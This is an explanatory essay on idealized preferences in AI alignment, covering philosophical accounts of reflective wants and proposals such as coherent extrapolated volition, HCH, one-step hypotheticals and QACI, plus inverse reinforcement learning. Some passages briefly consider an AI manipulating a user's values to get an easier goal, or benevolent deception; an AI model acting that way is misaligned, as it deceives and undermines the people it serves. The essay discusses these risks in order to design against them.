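# Idealized preferences in AI alignment: whether what people would want on reflection can be predicted or must be chosen

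## How does what a person would want on reflection differ from what moves them now?

An idealized preference is what a person would want after some stated improvement, such as more information, more time to think or fewer mistakes in reasoning. Moral philosophers have discussed such preferences for more than a century, mainly to say what is good for someone. They now matter to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want, because several proposals would have a system serve what people would want on reflection rather than the wants behind their everyday choices. Nobody can observe an idealized preference, because the person has not undergone the improvement. Whether a claim about one is true can depend heavily on which improvement the speaker has in mind.

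Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), an early proposal about what a very powerful AI should aim at, gives a simple example. Fred faces two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. He wants the diamond and guesses that it is in box A, so he asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. His desire for the diamond led him to box A only because he had a false belief about where it was. Had he known, he would have chosen box B. Yudkowsky calls this informed choice Fred's "volition", as opposed to his decision.

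Yudkowsky lists four ways to describe what goes wrong if a helper simply hands Fred box A: he will be disappointed when he opens it; he will predictably look back and wish he had picked the other box; he wanted whichever box held the diamond all along; and he would have chosen differently if he had known the facts. All four descriptions support giving him box B, so it hardly matters which one we use. In other cases, they can support different choices. Suppose a family pushes a seventeen-year-old who wants to be a musician into law school, and at forty she is happy and glad they did it. Her later satisfaction and her hindsight both support law school. But at seventeen she may have had no desire that law would satisfy, and perhaps no fact about legal careers would have changed her mind.

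A behaviour-driving preference is anything in a person's present psychology that makes them more likely to choose one option over another. It can be a considered goal, a habit, an impulse or an inclination based on a mistake, like Fred's leaning towards box A. An idealized preference is what the person would want after a specified improvement. It is called a reflective preference if the improvement consists of further thought or discussion. The idealization procedure is the full description of the improvement: what the person learns, in what order, for how long, in what company, and when the process stops.

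To work out what Fred would want on reflection, we only have to imagine that he knows where the diamond is. Yudkowsky observes that this Fred is so similar to the actual one that people skip the intermediate step and just say that Fred wants box B. Yudkowsky then imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI and asks him a harder question, which is what the code of a safe AI should look like. To answer, Fred would need years of education, answers to moral questions he cannot yet ask, and perhaps more intelligence. Different possible future Freds would probably write different AIs.

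Yudkowsky uses "distance" for how far an extrapolation is from the person as they are now. At short distance, Fred, the person in his example, would readily agree with the result once someone explained it. At medium distance, he would agree only after long education and argument, and at long distance, his present self would find the result incomprehensible. Any such extrapolation needs a defined process that turns knowledge of Fred into an answer. Giving a process the right name does not make it the right process, which Yudkowsky illustrates with a joke about imagining Fred replaced by a potted plant and decoding the waving of its leaves.

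### The free settings in an ordinary case

Less exotic examples have the same gap in them. A woman orders an expensive road bike at half past midnight, after an hour of watching videos of a race. Something in her at that moment favoured the bike over the money, and that is her behaviour-driving preference. Whether she would want the bike on reflection depends on how one fills in "on reflection":

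- What does she learn? Reviews of the bike might leave her keen. A list of her own past purchases, including the rowing machine under the bed, might not.
- How long does she have? A night's sleep could kill the wish, and a month of good weather could bring it back.
- What mood is she in? Calm seems the obvious setting, but excitement may be a large part of what she would get out of cycling, and a version of her who feels none of it could undervalue the bike.
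- Who is with her? A partner who worries about the rent and a friend who races will raise different considerations, all of them true.
- When does it stop? If she changes her mind on Tuesday and changes it back on Friday, the answer depends on the day.

Definitions in the philosophical literature fix some of these settings and leave others open. *Preferences* (2006, last revised 2022), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quotes the philosopher Richard Arneson's definition of a person's "ideally considered preferences" as those the person would have after thorough deliberation with full pertinent information, in a calm mood, while thinking clearly and making no errors of reasoning. This definition covers information and mood but not company or the order in which the information arrives, and only the word "thorough" bears on when to stop deliberating. The entry adds that there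 seems to be no easy way to work out these ideal preferences from a person's actual preferences and circumstances.

### What a machine would have to work out

An AI system that tries to answer such questions needs a world model, which is a probabilistic account of how the world works. A weather model, for example, takes in today's pressure readings and gives a probability of rain tomorrow. A model of the woman with the bike would give probabilities for what she will look at, buy and send back.

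Models of this kind often contain latent variables, which are quantities that nobody observes directly but that the model infers because they help explain what people do observe. For example, the woman's enthusiasm for sports equipment could be a latent variable that would explain a string of purchases.

A preference that drives behaviour is a natural candidate for a latent variable, because it is among the causes of the data. An idealized preference caused none of her purchases. It is the answer to a counterfactual question, which asks what would have happened under conditions that did not hold. One possible answer is that she would not have bought the bike if she had gone to bed at eleven, and her other evenings or similar customers may provide decent evidence for that. The same wish can be part of both kinds of preference. Fred's wish for the diamond moved his hand towards box A, and it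 would also have moved his hand towards box B.

Whether she would still want the bike after a night's sleep is an empirical question, meaning one about what is the case, and observation can help answer it, if only indirectly. Whether her preference in the morning should override the one she had at midnight is a normative question, which concerns what people ought to do or value. Many philosophers hold that empirical premises alone cannot settle a normative question, a principle often called Hume's Law.

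Writers on alignment make a similar distinction. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) divides the alignment problem into a technical and a normative part. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) separates the normative problem of deciding what the target should be from the epistemic problem of finding out what humans in fact want, and adds another problem for targets that change over time. Idealized preferences are hard to place in this scheme. Before anyone can investigate "What would she want?" as a question about what humans want, someone has to specify the conditions under which she would want it.

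### Where the idea comes from

Nineteenth-century economists largely thought that people prefer whatever gives them more pleasure. Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, and in 1938 Paul Samuelson went further by proposing to define preference by choice, without reference to mental states. In the simplest version of this "revealed preference" approach, X is at least as good as Y for a person if the person picks X from some set of options that also contains Y. Consistency conditions make the definition testable against people's actual choices. The best known, the weak axiom of revealed preference, requires that someone who picks X when Y is available never picks Y and leaves X when choosing from another set that contains both.

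People break the axiom for ordinary reasons. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a polite dinner guest declines the last apple in the bowl but would have taken it if there had also been an orange. Her taste for apples is the same in both situations, but taking the last piece of fruit is a different act from taking one of two. Most economists did not fully adopt Samuelson's view, and philosophers still argue over whether preferences are mental states that can cause choices or only summaries of patterns in choice. A leading argument for mental states is that many choices, including Fred's, depend on beliefs about what the options will bring. If we record only which box Fred took, we can conclude that he prefers box A, but we have no basis for calling his choice a mistake.

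Much of current AI training also starts from choices. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) describes how developers train models on people's rankings and comparisons of outputs, usually assuming that a system that matches human preferences will match human values too. Li credits Samuelson with the notion of ideal preferences as well as revealed ones, but the notion of ideal preferences is older. Heathwood, in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (2016), finds it in *The Methods of Ethics*, where Henry Sidgwick considers equating a person's good with what the person would desire given "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of how things would turn out. Sidgwick did not adopt this view in the end, but John Rawls later built on it.

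Roderick Firth's ideal observer theory, from 1952, belongs to a related tradition that goes back to David Hume and Adam Smith. Firth proposed that to call something right or wrong is to say how an ideal observer who knows every non-ethical fact would react to it. Firth himself wrote that any plausible description of such an observer would be "a partial description of God". Ben-Moshe objects in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory* that it is then unclear how anyone could know this observer's reactions, or why they should bind or motivate people.

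Firth analysed moral judgment, and his observer is impartial. Richard Brandt and Peter Railton asked instead about the individual's own desires. In 1979 Brandt proposed a test in which a person repeatedly and vividly brings to mind the information relevant to a desire, to see whether the desire changes.

Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated and doesn't know it, and milk would make him worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, who has complete and vivid knowledge of Lonnie's body, history and surroundings and reasons without error about means to ends. If he were to find himself in Lonnie's place, Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear fluids. Railton doesn't use what Lonnie-Plus wants for himself, because someone who knows everything may have quite different needs. Heathwood quotes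 James Griffin's example of caviar, which someone with an educated palate would want but which wouldn't benefit someone without one.

Some of the standard cases prove little, because the person's mistake can be explained without any ideal self. Heathwood considers a person who craves cherry pie and has unknowingly developed a severe allergy to cherries. The usual response is that the person would not want the pie if fully informed. But eating it would also frustrate many desires the person already has, such as the desires to avoid being sick and to go on a hike. Lonnie, likewise, already wants his stomach to settle. A method that only corrects beliefs about means may handle these cases. The real test is whether idealizing a person would change what they want for its own sake.

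### Fact or decision

On one view, idealized preferences are facts about people, and a good enough model could predict them. Railton holds that ordinary facts about Lonnie's constitution and circumstances make it true that he has an interest in clear fluids. Lonnie-Plus's advice responds to those facts and doesn't create them. Railton concedes that giving someone full knowledge may disturb the psychology being studied, but points out that merely asking people what they want does this too. He also asks whether the desires of the ideal self are definite enough. He suggests that there are fairly definite answers about how one changed belief would shift a person's desires, and that a large change could consist of many small ones if their order makes no difference in the end, which he admits is a big "if".

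Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* makes a similar argument in the alignment literature. In its example, a friend asks for orange juice, but there is none in the refrigerator, so you bring lemonade because you imagine what your friend would want if they knew what you know. People often make such predictions correctly. For Arbital, the result of extrapolating a person at a given moment is fixed, roughly like the number of apples on a table, even if everyone miscounts. Nobody can run the whole extrapolation, but a sufficiently intelligent AI with a good model of someone's mind could approximate it and tell that person something true that they didn't already know.

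On the opposing view, nobody can make the prediction until someone has decided, on normative grounds, which idealization counts. Even a perfect model of the woman with the bike would predict that she keeps it under one procedure and returns it under another, so more accuracy would not produce a single answer. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues similarly that present preferences differ across time horizons and levels of abstraction, with nothing to mark which layer has authority. Even the best-informed wants may not deserve full authority. *Position* (2026), which favours an idealized target over revealed preference, would still require an AI to be honest if idealized humanity endorsed some benevolent deception.

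Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, imagines a traveller called David, who is miserable abroad and doesn't know that there is a music festival near his apartment. Suppose that full information would make David love music. Zhuang asks why that would give the actual David, who may feel nothing for music, a reason to go. If the theory defines David's good by what he already likes, Zhuang argues, his good is no longer independent of his present attitudes. If it uses what he would come to like instead, his good may leave him indifferent. Railton has a partial reply, because David-Plus, the fully informed David, is advising the actual David and would presumably not recommend a festival he would hate. But the reply needs a limit on how much David's tastes may change before the advice concerns somebody else, and Railton's description of the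 ideal self does not include one.

Someone who thinks the procedure for reflection must first be chosen on normative grounds can still accept that, once it is fully specified, its outcome is an empirical matter, perhaps one with only a probability distribution for an answer. The two sides disagree about whether a person's own psychology already determines the procedure. Arbital proposes that the extrapolation include valid arguments and exclude whatever merely changes minds, such as a pattern of pixels that hijacks the brain, with the line drawn by standards that people themselves endorse. A critic will ask which standards those are, since a person may draw the line differently at midnight than after a month's thought.

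## Which alignment proposals aim at idealized preferences, and what do they ask the machine to compute?

A designer who wants an AI to serve idealized preferences has to give it an idealization procedure it can use. A machine can't compute the result of "thorough deliberation", which a philosopher can leave vague, until what the deliberation involves is specified.

The alternatives to such a procedure look worse. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* considers what the ancient Greeks should have done if they had built a superintelligent AI. A fixed list of their goals might have committed the future to glorious deaths in battle. An instruction to do whatever is right would not have specified a question for the machine to answer. They could have told it to predict what civilization would think in a thousand years, but the AI's own actions would affect what people came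 to think, and people left to themselves might by then have ruined their minds while trying to improve them.

The remaining option is to give the AI a procedure for finding out what to value, an approach the philosopher Nick Bostrom named indirect normativity. The proposed procedures differ in what they change about the person, how long the person thinks, and whether the result is a choice, a score for each action or a ranking of whole worlds.

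### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky described his target, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), in what he called poetic terms, as what we would want if we were changed in four ways: if we knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people we would like to be, and had grown up further together.

Knowing more corrects mistakes like Fred's guess about the diamond. Thinking faster would help a man who wants to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but who after another week's thought would prefer a simple method using three ropes and a teddy bear. Yudkowsky also includes thinking smarter under this phrase, with more neurons if necessary. Growing up together means that the model should show people changing through contact with others, as they do in life, rather than making every decision alone. He allows the extrapolation to leave out some social influences,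 such as the most appealing trash-talk television.

The condition that we be the people we would like to be changes what someone wants the most. Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve and explains that Steve hurts people and has to be stopped. An AI inspecting Fred's mind finds that he is acting out of hatred and that his explanation is a rationalization. It also finds that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing and that he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. When the AI models a version of Fred with less hatred, that version is horrified by the plan. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the murder out of Fred's volition. The procedure favours Fred's principle over his equally real hatred because Fred himself would, so the result depends on a meta-preference, which is a preference about one's own preferences.

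Arbital's later version replaces the poetry with three directions in which to extrapolate an individual:

- **Knowledge.** The person has more true beliefs about facts and about the likely outcomes of actions.
- **Arguments.** The person can consider more arguments and judge whether they are valid. Someone who wants revenge on the Capulets might drop the wish after a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations.
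- **Reflectivity.** The person knows themselves better. Someone who campaigns against green shoes, supposedly out of goodness of heart, might stop on seeing a printout of their emotions that showed a lot of bitterness towards people who wear them.

Reflectivity also includes somewhat more self-control, and Arbital acknowledges that this raises the question of which parts of the self should control which others. The three directions do not include growing up together.

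CEV's output is a set of wishes that the extrapolated people agree on, each with some measure of how firm it is. Besides distance, Yudkowsky uses spread and muddle to measure an individual's volition. Spread is unpredictability, as when the best available forecast is a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when you would not want the banana once you had it but would complain indignantly if you didn't get it.

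The AI acts where many people's volitions agree strongly, with little spread or muddle and no strong opposition. Intensity counts as well as numbers, so a clear, strong preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Yudkowsky also wants the AI to be slower to act on a "yes" than on a "no". Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons we cannot understand. He thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that exist. If the extrapolation becomes too chaotic, a young AI should leave the problem pending, call a programmer or shut down rather than guess.

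In Arbital's example of the same rule, nearly everyone would on reflection object to a machine that turned them into paperclips, but people would still disagree about pizza toppings. The AI should therefore prevent people from being turned into paperclips but not interfere with their choice of toppings.

One person can be incoherent too. Arbital describes someone who picks onions over pineapple on pizza, pineapple over mushrooms, and mushrooms over onions. Psychologists have produced such circular preferences in experiments. No ranking fits these choices, but one could still reasonably help by offering all three toppings at once to see which the person takes, working out which they would enjoy most, or letting them choose and making sure the pizza isn't poisonous. One could also predict what they would ask for after learning that their preferences are circular. If that prediction varies wildly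 with how the circle is explained, Arbital recommends falling back on one of the other methods. This is good advice for a friend, but a designer also has to choose the rule that applies when idealization gives no stable answer.

### What CEV leaves open

Arbital concedes that even terms like "know more" and "extrapolate a human" seem complicated and value-laden. For example, a person can know more about meat by reading a table of figures or by watching film from inside a slaughterhouse. Both sources are accurate, but they may well lead to different choices about eating meat. The suggested workaround is to build a system that learns what people mean by their instructions, and then instruct it to carry out CEV. The designers would not have to define "know more" formally, but they would rely on whatever the system had learned about how people use the phrase.

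They would also rely on their own sense of what a good answer looks like. If a CEV algorithm reported that there was no coherent sense in which people would want to avoid being eaten by a paperclip-making machine, Arbital would conclude that somebody had picked a silly way to construe volition. That seems right, but it means that some outputs count as evidence against the procedure. Arbital also cautions that if a project needed a dozen attempts to pass this test, the one that finally passed would probably still have hidden flaws.

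Arbital advises against CEV as the goal of a first system because the mission is open-ended, the goal refers back to itself, and the whole stack of learned components would have to work the first time. It recommends that a first advanced AI carry out limited tasks. CEV is meant for a later system, as a goal that people inside and outside the project can agree on beforehand. Arbital compares these people to two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Neither would accept an AI with the other's figure built in, and a compromise figure would satisfy neither, but both might accept an AI that weighs the evidence by rules they share. The comparison supports CEV only if people can agree on what counts as weighing a person's values properly, which is harder than agreeing on the rules of probability.

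Yudkowsky holds human helpers to a much tighter standard than the AI. He writes that people should not extrapolate a friend's volition past the point where the friend would readily agree, because they are bad at it and too fond of running others' lives for their own good. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend's view stands. He notes that society recognizes some exceptions, such as parents and children, but calls them dangerous. He says that different precautions apply to "genies".

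### One person with plenty of time

In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano tried to avoid defining terms like "know more" by leaving that task to a hypothetical person. To his knowledge, his proposal was the first precise specification of a goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He did not think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI.

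Christiano later explained the two parts of this construction in a discussion titled *What is paul-boxing?* The input is a record of what reaches a real person in a box and what they do in response. The specification treats the simplest model that fits this record as the person. It then places the modelled person in a hypothetical environment favourable to thinking, with powerful computing resources. What they would eventually decide there defines the AI's utility function, which gives every possible outcome a number, higher for better outcomes. Christiano calls this "explicit" extrapolation, because the definition refers to what a person would actually do in a described situation.

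Unlike Yudkowsky's proposal, which changes the person, Christiano's changes the person's surroundings. The person in the hypothetical environment can look things up, change their mind and stop when satisfied, so the designer does not have to decide which facts matter or which desires to discount. But the designer does have to decide what makes an environment favourable. Someone who spends a very long time alone with an enormous computer may form strange opinions, and Christiano later worried that the 2012 version depends on the decisions of hypothetical people very unlike real ones. He also doubted whether an AI could reason well about such an abstract definition. A later version of his proposal refers instead to people who live in the real world under an AI's protection and say what they want for their own future.

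No AI could run the whole deliberation before it had to act. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, a page from Christiano's blog on AI control, shows how an AI could use the definition anyway. Write U(w) for how good the person would judge a possible world w to be after an idealized process of reflection. The AI should then take the action a for which the expected value

E[U(w) | do(a)]

is highest. Christiano goes on to define a second function, U′(a), for how good the person would judge the action a itself to be after such reflection, and has the AI maximize E[U′(a)] instead.

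In both cases the AI treats the outcome of reflection as uncertain. Suppose it assigns a 70% probability that the person would, on reflection, score a bold plan at 8, and a 30% probability that they would score it at −50. The expected score is 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × (−50) = −9.4, so a dull plan that would certainly score 1 is better. The AI can work out that it should avoid the bold plan without determining what the person would conclude.

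Christiano gives two reasons for scoring actions rather than possible worlds. Possible worlds are vast, and people might have to think so long to evaluate one that they became very different from who they are now, whereas actions are "close to home". Scoring actions also lets the person's reflection settle questions that the designers would otherwise have to answer first, such as what "do(a)" means. The reflection would have to be good enough to understand what each action leads to, but he thinks it only needs to be as wise as the AI, because the AI cannot act on consequences it cannot foresee. Both definitions still contain the phrase "an idealized process of reflection", however, so the formulas are only as specific as the description of that process.

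### A person who can consult copies

In *Implementing our considered judgment*, Christiano defines "considered judgment" more precisely. A person receives a question Q and spends a few days on it with the usual tools, including reasoning, programming, experiments and conversation. They also have an oracle that immediately returns their own considered judgment on any other question, which is whatever they would have written if they had received that question instead of Q.

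The definition is circular, and Christiano handles the circle mathematically. Let J be any function from questions to answers. Let R[J] be the function that results when the person answers each question after a few days with access to J. Then J reflects the person's considered judgment if

J = R[J],

so that further reflection with J's help leaves every answer as it was. A theorem of Brouwer's guarantees that at least one such J exists, if J may give its answers at random with fixed probabilities.

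The circle can, for example, work out whether White wins from a given chess position. The person lists White's possible moves and asks the oracle whether White wins after each. Each question leads to more of the same kind, until the position is checkmate and the person can answer directly. If all the direct answers are right, so are the answers that depend on them. Together, the people in the process search the entire game, though none of them thinks for more than a few days.

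Christiano calls a closely related process HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". *Humans consulting HCH* defines it as a process in which a person can consult a machine that answers every question exactly as that person would if they had access to the same machine. Christiano regards HCH as the best precise model available of a person's enlightened judgment, but also as "a pretty problematic model" with few rivals.

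In the 2012 procedure, one individual could deliberate for ages and drift far from where they began, whereas in HCH every copy stays close to the actual person and additional reflection comes from consulting more copies. HCH therefore favours questions that split into parts, such as chess problems. Whether someone would on reflection prefer life in the country may not split so well. Part of what would change their mind could be spending a winter there, which a copy cannot do in three days of thinking and reading other copies' reports.

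The circular definition may also fail to pick out a single answer. A commenter on Paul Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018) pointed out that the process probably has many fixed points, some of them weird. For example, suppose a person answers every question by putting it to the machine and copying the reply. A machine that always answers "yes" then satisfies the definition, and so does one that always answers "no". Christiano gives a less artificial example, in which a chess analyst who forgets that positions can repeat may send the oracle round in a loop. Every position in the loop could then have any value.

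He also considers a malicious fixed point, an answer V so persuasive that anyone who reads it replies to their own question with V. He thinks this is unlikely because people can answer some questions without help and can check their reasoning in enormous detail. If checking were not enough, he would restrict the process to chains of questions that end.

Another worry is that the person may not reason well enough to start with. On this definition, a four-year-old's considered judgment about political economy would probably be no better than the child's immediate reaction. Christiano thinks adults may have passed a threshold, because they know to ask questions like "How should I approach this?" and have time to use the answers. He accepts that if there is no such threshold, the child's failure suggests adults would fail too, though their considered judgment might still be much wiser than they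 are.

Something like HCH can be built, which is an advantage over the 2012 procedure. A prediction algorithm P can predict what a person would say after consulting P. In Christiano's scheme, P answers 99% of questions by itself, and the person takes the time to answer the remaining 1%, providing training data. The training questions must resemble those that will come up in use. If they were random strings of bits, almost all of them would be garbage, and an algorithm could be right 99.999% of the time while getting every meaningful question wrong. Christiano therefore proposes that the algorithm generate the training questions by predicting which questions people will ask while answering others.

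Comparing the predictions with the 1% of real answers can show whether the predictions are accurate, but not whether a few days with a question-answering machine are the right conditions for finding out what the person would want. Christiano is also unsure that the real answers would keep reflecting the person's judgment as the system became more capable. A cautious person who distrusts surprising replies would get less out of the machine, and a less cautious one might reach conclusions they would not have wanted to reach.

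### First reactions to unfamiliar questions

Stuart Armstrong, who has written a series of essays on how an AI could learn a person's preferences, stays much closer to the actual person. People have few of their preferences in mind at any given moment. Someone busy explaining an idea is not thinking about music, but could say at once which music they like if a friend asked. *One-step hypothetical preferences* compares this to the knowledge of translators, who may be unable to describe what they know until they see the words.

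The input to Armstrong's proposal is a collection of short interventions, such as a friend's question, an email, or something on a television in the background. Each would cause the person to use a mental model M to picture a situation and judge one state of affairs in it better than another. Armstrong represents this judgment with a function J, where J(s, t) is positive if the person thinks s is better than t, and its magnitude represents how strongly they feel. J is antisymmetric, meaning J(t, s) = −J(s, t), and is undefined for the many pairs the person isn't thinking about.

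If H is the set of interventions that could happen over a week, the procedure defines a map

h ↦ (M, J)

from each intervention h in H to the model and judgment it would produce. Nobody could try the whole of H on a real person. The AI's task is to estimate the map, and it never has to carry out the interventions. The person would not even need to say anything in reply, because the definition refers to what they would think.

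Armstrong's map treats each intervention as the first of its week. The woman with the road bike might react differently if asked about the rent and then about racing than if asked in the opposite order. The map records her reaction to each question as if she had not heard the other. Armstrong does this to minimize the AI's power to change a person's values while appearing to discover them. As a result, the map omits anything she would conclude only by considering the two questions together.

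Some interventions present the person with an issue they have never considered, such as a philosophical thought experiment or the question of whether a newly discovered tribe of Neanderthals should have human rights. Armstrong calls these one-step hypotheticals and describes them as a minimum extrapolation, the first tentative step of CEV. They cover only what the person would think on first considering the problem, with their intelligence unchanged.

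A reader asked Armstrong whether such questions reveal hidden preferences or force people to make them up, and he replied that it was a bit of both. He expects the answers to contradict each other, depending on wording and timing, more than answers to ordinary questions do, but not to be random. So the map doesn't output a single preference. A further step, with rules about which judgments count for more, has to turn the conflicting judgments into something an AI can act on. Armstrong took up that task in a June 2019 research agenda on synthesizing a person's preferences into a utility function.

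Another reader imagined someone who judges an apple better than an orange today and the orange better tomorrow, which breaks antisymmetry unless the state includes the date. Armstrong treats this as a preference that depends on circumstances. The reader accepted that but still worried that if a formal model can so easily omit a relevant condition in a choice of fruit, it may omit others that matter more.

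### A day's answer to a question nobody sent

In Tamsin Leake's question-answer counterfactual interval, or QACI, an AI actually sends its user a large file of random text, the "question". The user thinks about it for a day and sends back a file with an answer. The AI does nothing else until it receives the answer, then pursues a goal that depends on what the user would have answered if the question file had contained something different.

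The different file might, for example, ask for a good way to score the AI's actions. A day is not long enough for that, but the user can write down their progress, and the definition can pass these notes to the user at the start of another hypothetical version of the same day. Each version begins with the user as they were that morning, and the chain can continue for as long as the user likes, until one version returns a final answer in an agreed format. Because the real day is over before the AI starts to act, the AI cannot get an easier goal by influencing the real user, and the calculation uses the user's values as they were on that date.

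Leake and Persson put this into mathematics in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*. They mainly try to specify, for a machine, which event in the physical world is the question and what it would mean to change it. The definition covers many computable universes. In each, it searches for a pair of functions, one that splits a state of the world into the file and everything else, and one that puts the world back together with a different file of the same length. Pairs count for more if they are simple and quick to run, and if the altered world shares much of its past with the real one.

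The calculation then swaps in the new question and searches the future of the altered world for the reply. A cryptographic signature, computed from the reply and the new question together, marks the file that the search is looking for. The definition reads the reply as a piece of mathematics, which should yield a function

u : A → [0, 1]

that gives each action in the set A a score between 0 and 1. The AI's job is to guess which action would score well, using rough estimates where it cannot afford better ones.

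Leake and Persson believe they have filled in most of the critical details, but they mark several choices as provisional. The calculation produces many scoring functions, one for each hypothesis about where the files are, and they aren't sure whether the AI should average these functions or let them bargain. The larger gap is in the reflection itself, because the mathematics specifies in great detail how to find a file in a universe but includes almost nothing about how the user should spend the day. That depends on who the user is and on the advice they leave for the next day. *The QACI alignment plan*, an index of the research, groups some of it as an implementation of CEV or of the "long reflection", a proposed period in which humanity would think carefully about its values before doing anything irreversible.

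### The same idea as an instruction in English

A sufficiently good language model might make the formal definitions unnecessary. Oleg Trott's *Alignment* proposes giving a very capable model the goal of doing what a person X, as they were before superintelligence existed, would have wanted it to do after thinking carefully about it for a while. Trott argues that a smarter system would better understand the intended meaning and see that X would not have wanted it to turn everyone into paperclips. Like QACI, the proposal refers to a person as they were before the AI could manipulate them.

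A commenter replied that Trott had reinvented CEV for a single person, without the coherence. Another objected that a model trained to predict text would produce whatever would probably come after the instruction on the internet, rather than follow it. If the words introduce blueprints for a working fusion power plant, the text that follows on today's internet is fiction, because nobody knows how to build one, and a better predictor would only imitate that fiction more accurately. This objection applies to models that have learned only to predict text. A system that did follow instructions would still have to decide how long "a while" is and what "carefully" requires, because the instruction specifies neither.

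One participant in the same discussion suggested stopping the extrapolation at a moderately superhuman level, while the results still make sense. They guessed that extrapolation would be fairly stable for someone twice as intelligent who thinks for ten times as long with ten times the information, but might have no single end point as these quantities grow without limit. No experiment supports those figures, and somebody would have to judge when the results had stopped making sense.

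The table compares the procedures on the same kinds of settings that changed the result for the woman with the road bike.

| Procedure | Information | Time | Environment | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Everything the AI knows, all the arguments, full self-knowledge | No fixed length; the person thinks as fast as the AI | Other people who develop alongside (2004 version) | None for the extrapolation; the AI holds back where the results are unclear or conflict |
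| Christiano's 2012 formalization | Whatever the person looks up or works out | As long as the person needs | Hypothetical and favourable, with powerful computers | The person delivers a final decision |
| Considered judgment and HCH | Whatever the person finds out, plus answers from copies | A few days for each question | Ordinary tools and company, plus a machine that imitates the person | Each copy stops after its few days; the chain of questions may never end |
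| One-step hypotheticals | One question, message or event | A first reaction, at some point in a set period such as a week | The person's ordinary life | The first judgment |
| QACI | The substituted file, which can include notes from earlier days | One day per question, with any number of days | The user's real surroundings on one past day | The user returns an answer in the agreed final format |
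| Trott's instruction | Unstated | "A while" | The world before superintelligence | Unstated |

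## Can behaviour reveal a preference that does not cause it?

All the procedures in the table depend on predictions about a particular person, and most of what a machine can learn about people comes from what they do. Economists and computer scientists have methods for inferring the preferences that caused a person's behaviour. An idealized preference did not cause any of that behaviour, so these methods can reveal it only indirectly.

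### From choices to rewards

In reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and trains a machine to collect high scores. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, the machine instead observes someone's behaviour and estimates the reward function that would explain it. IRL treats that function as a hidden cause of the person's choices. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) write that they know of no larger published application than one for Google Maps. Researchers there estimated travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and used them to improve the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

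A reward function doesn't predict behaviour by itself, because two people with the same wants may pursue them with different skill. IRL therefore needs a model of how rationally the person chooses. The most common one is the softmax rule, also known as Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of choosing an option a is

P(a) = exp(βU(a)) / Σ exp(βU(b)),

where U(a) is how much the person values a, and the sum runs over all the available options b. The number β measures rationality. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows they become almost certain to take the option they value most.

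Economists use the same formula but usually explain the randomness differently. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe the softmax rule as a model of people who sometimes fail to choose what is best for them. In the economic models that Rawat and Rust survey, people always choose what is best for them at that moment, and their choices look random only because the researcher can't see everything that matters to them. A driver who takes the slower road has made a mistake under the first explanation, but under the second may have wanted to pass a petrol station. The formula fits the data equally well either way, but the driver's choice needs correcting only if it was a mistake.

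### A common source

A person's present state of mind, including their tastes, beliefs, habits and ways of reasoning, produces their behaviour. The same state also determines what they would want after going through an idealization procedure, or at least how likely each answer is. Behaviour is therefore evidence about the idealized preference even though neither causes the other, just as a falling barometer is evidence of a coming storm because low air pressure causes both.

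If S is the person's state of mind, D the observed behaviour, K the full description of the idealization procedure and V the idealized preference, then

P(V | D, K) = Σ P(V | S, K) × P(S | D),

where the sum runs over the possible states of mind. The factor P(S | D) is a conclusion about the person's psychology, drawn from what they did. The factor P(V | S, K) is a forecast of what someone in that state would want after the procedure. The procedure K is an input to the forecast, and no amount of data about the person's behaviour will supply it.

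The evidence also gets weaker as the idealization procedure gets more ambitious. We might be able to use a month of someone's lunches to predict quite well what they would eat after a good night's sleep. The same record would be much less useful for predicting what they would eat after a year studying nutrition and animal farming, because that would depend on parts of their mind they don't use when choosing lunch.

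### Nina and the crisps

Suppose Nina eats at a canteen that fries its own crisps, and the smell reaches the counter. She picks crisps over fruit on 70% of days. With β = 1 and only two options, the softmax rule becomes

P(crisps) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(g + b))),

where g is the gap in utility between crisps and fruit, and b is an extra push towards crisps that comes from the smell.

In Model A, Nina likes crisps better and the smell has no effect, so g = +0.847 and b = 0. In Model B, she likes fruit better but the smell biases her towards crisps, so g = −0.653 and b = +1.5. In both models g + b = 0.847, which gives a 70% chance of crisps. We cannot distinguish the models by observing more lunches near the fryer, because they give the same probability to every sequence of choices. Without the smell, however, the chance of crisps is 70% in Model A and about 34% in Model B.

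Suppose the idealization procedure only removes the smell. An observer who considers both models equally likely should assign a 52% probability to Nina picking crisps. Then the canteen repairs its extractor fan, and Nina picks crisps on three of the next ten days. These choices are about 28 times as likely under Model B as under Model A, so the observer should be about 97% confident in Model B.

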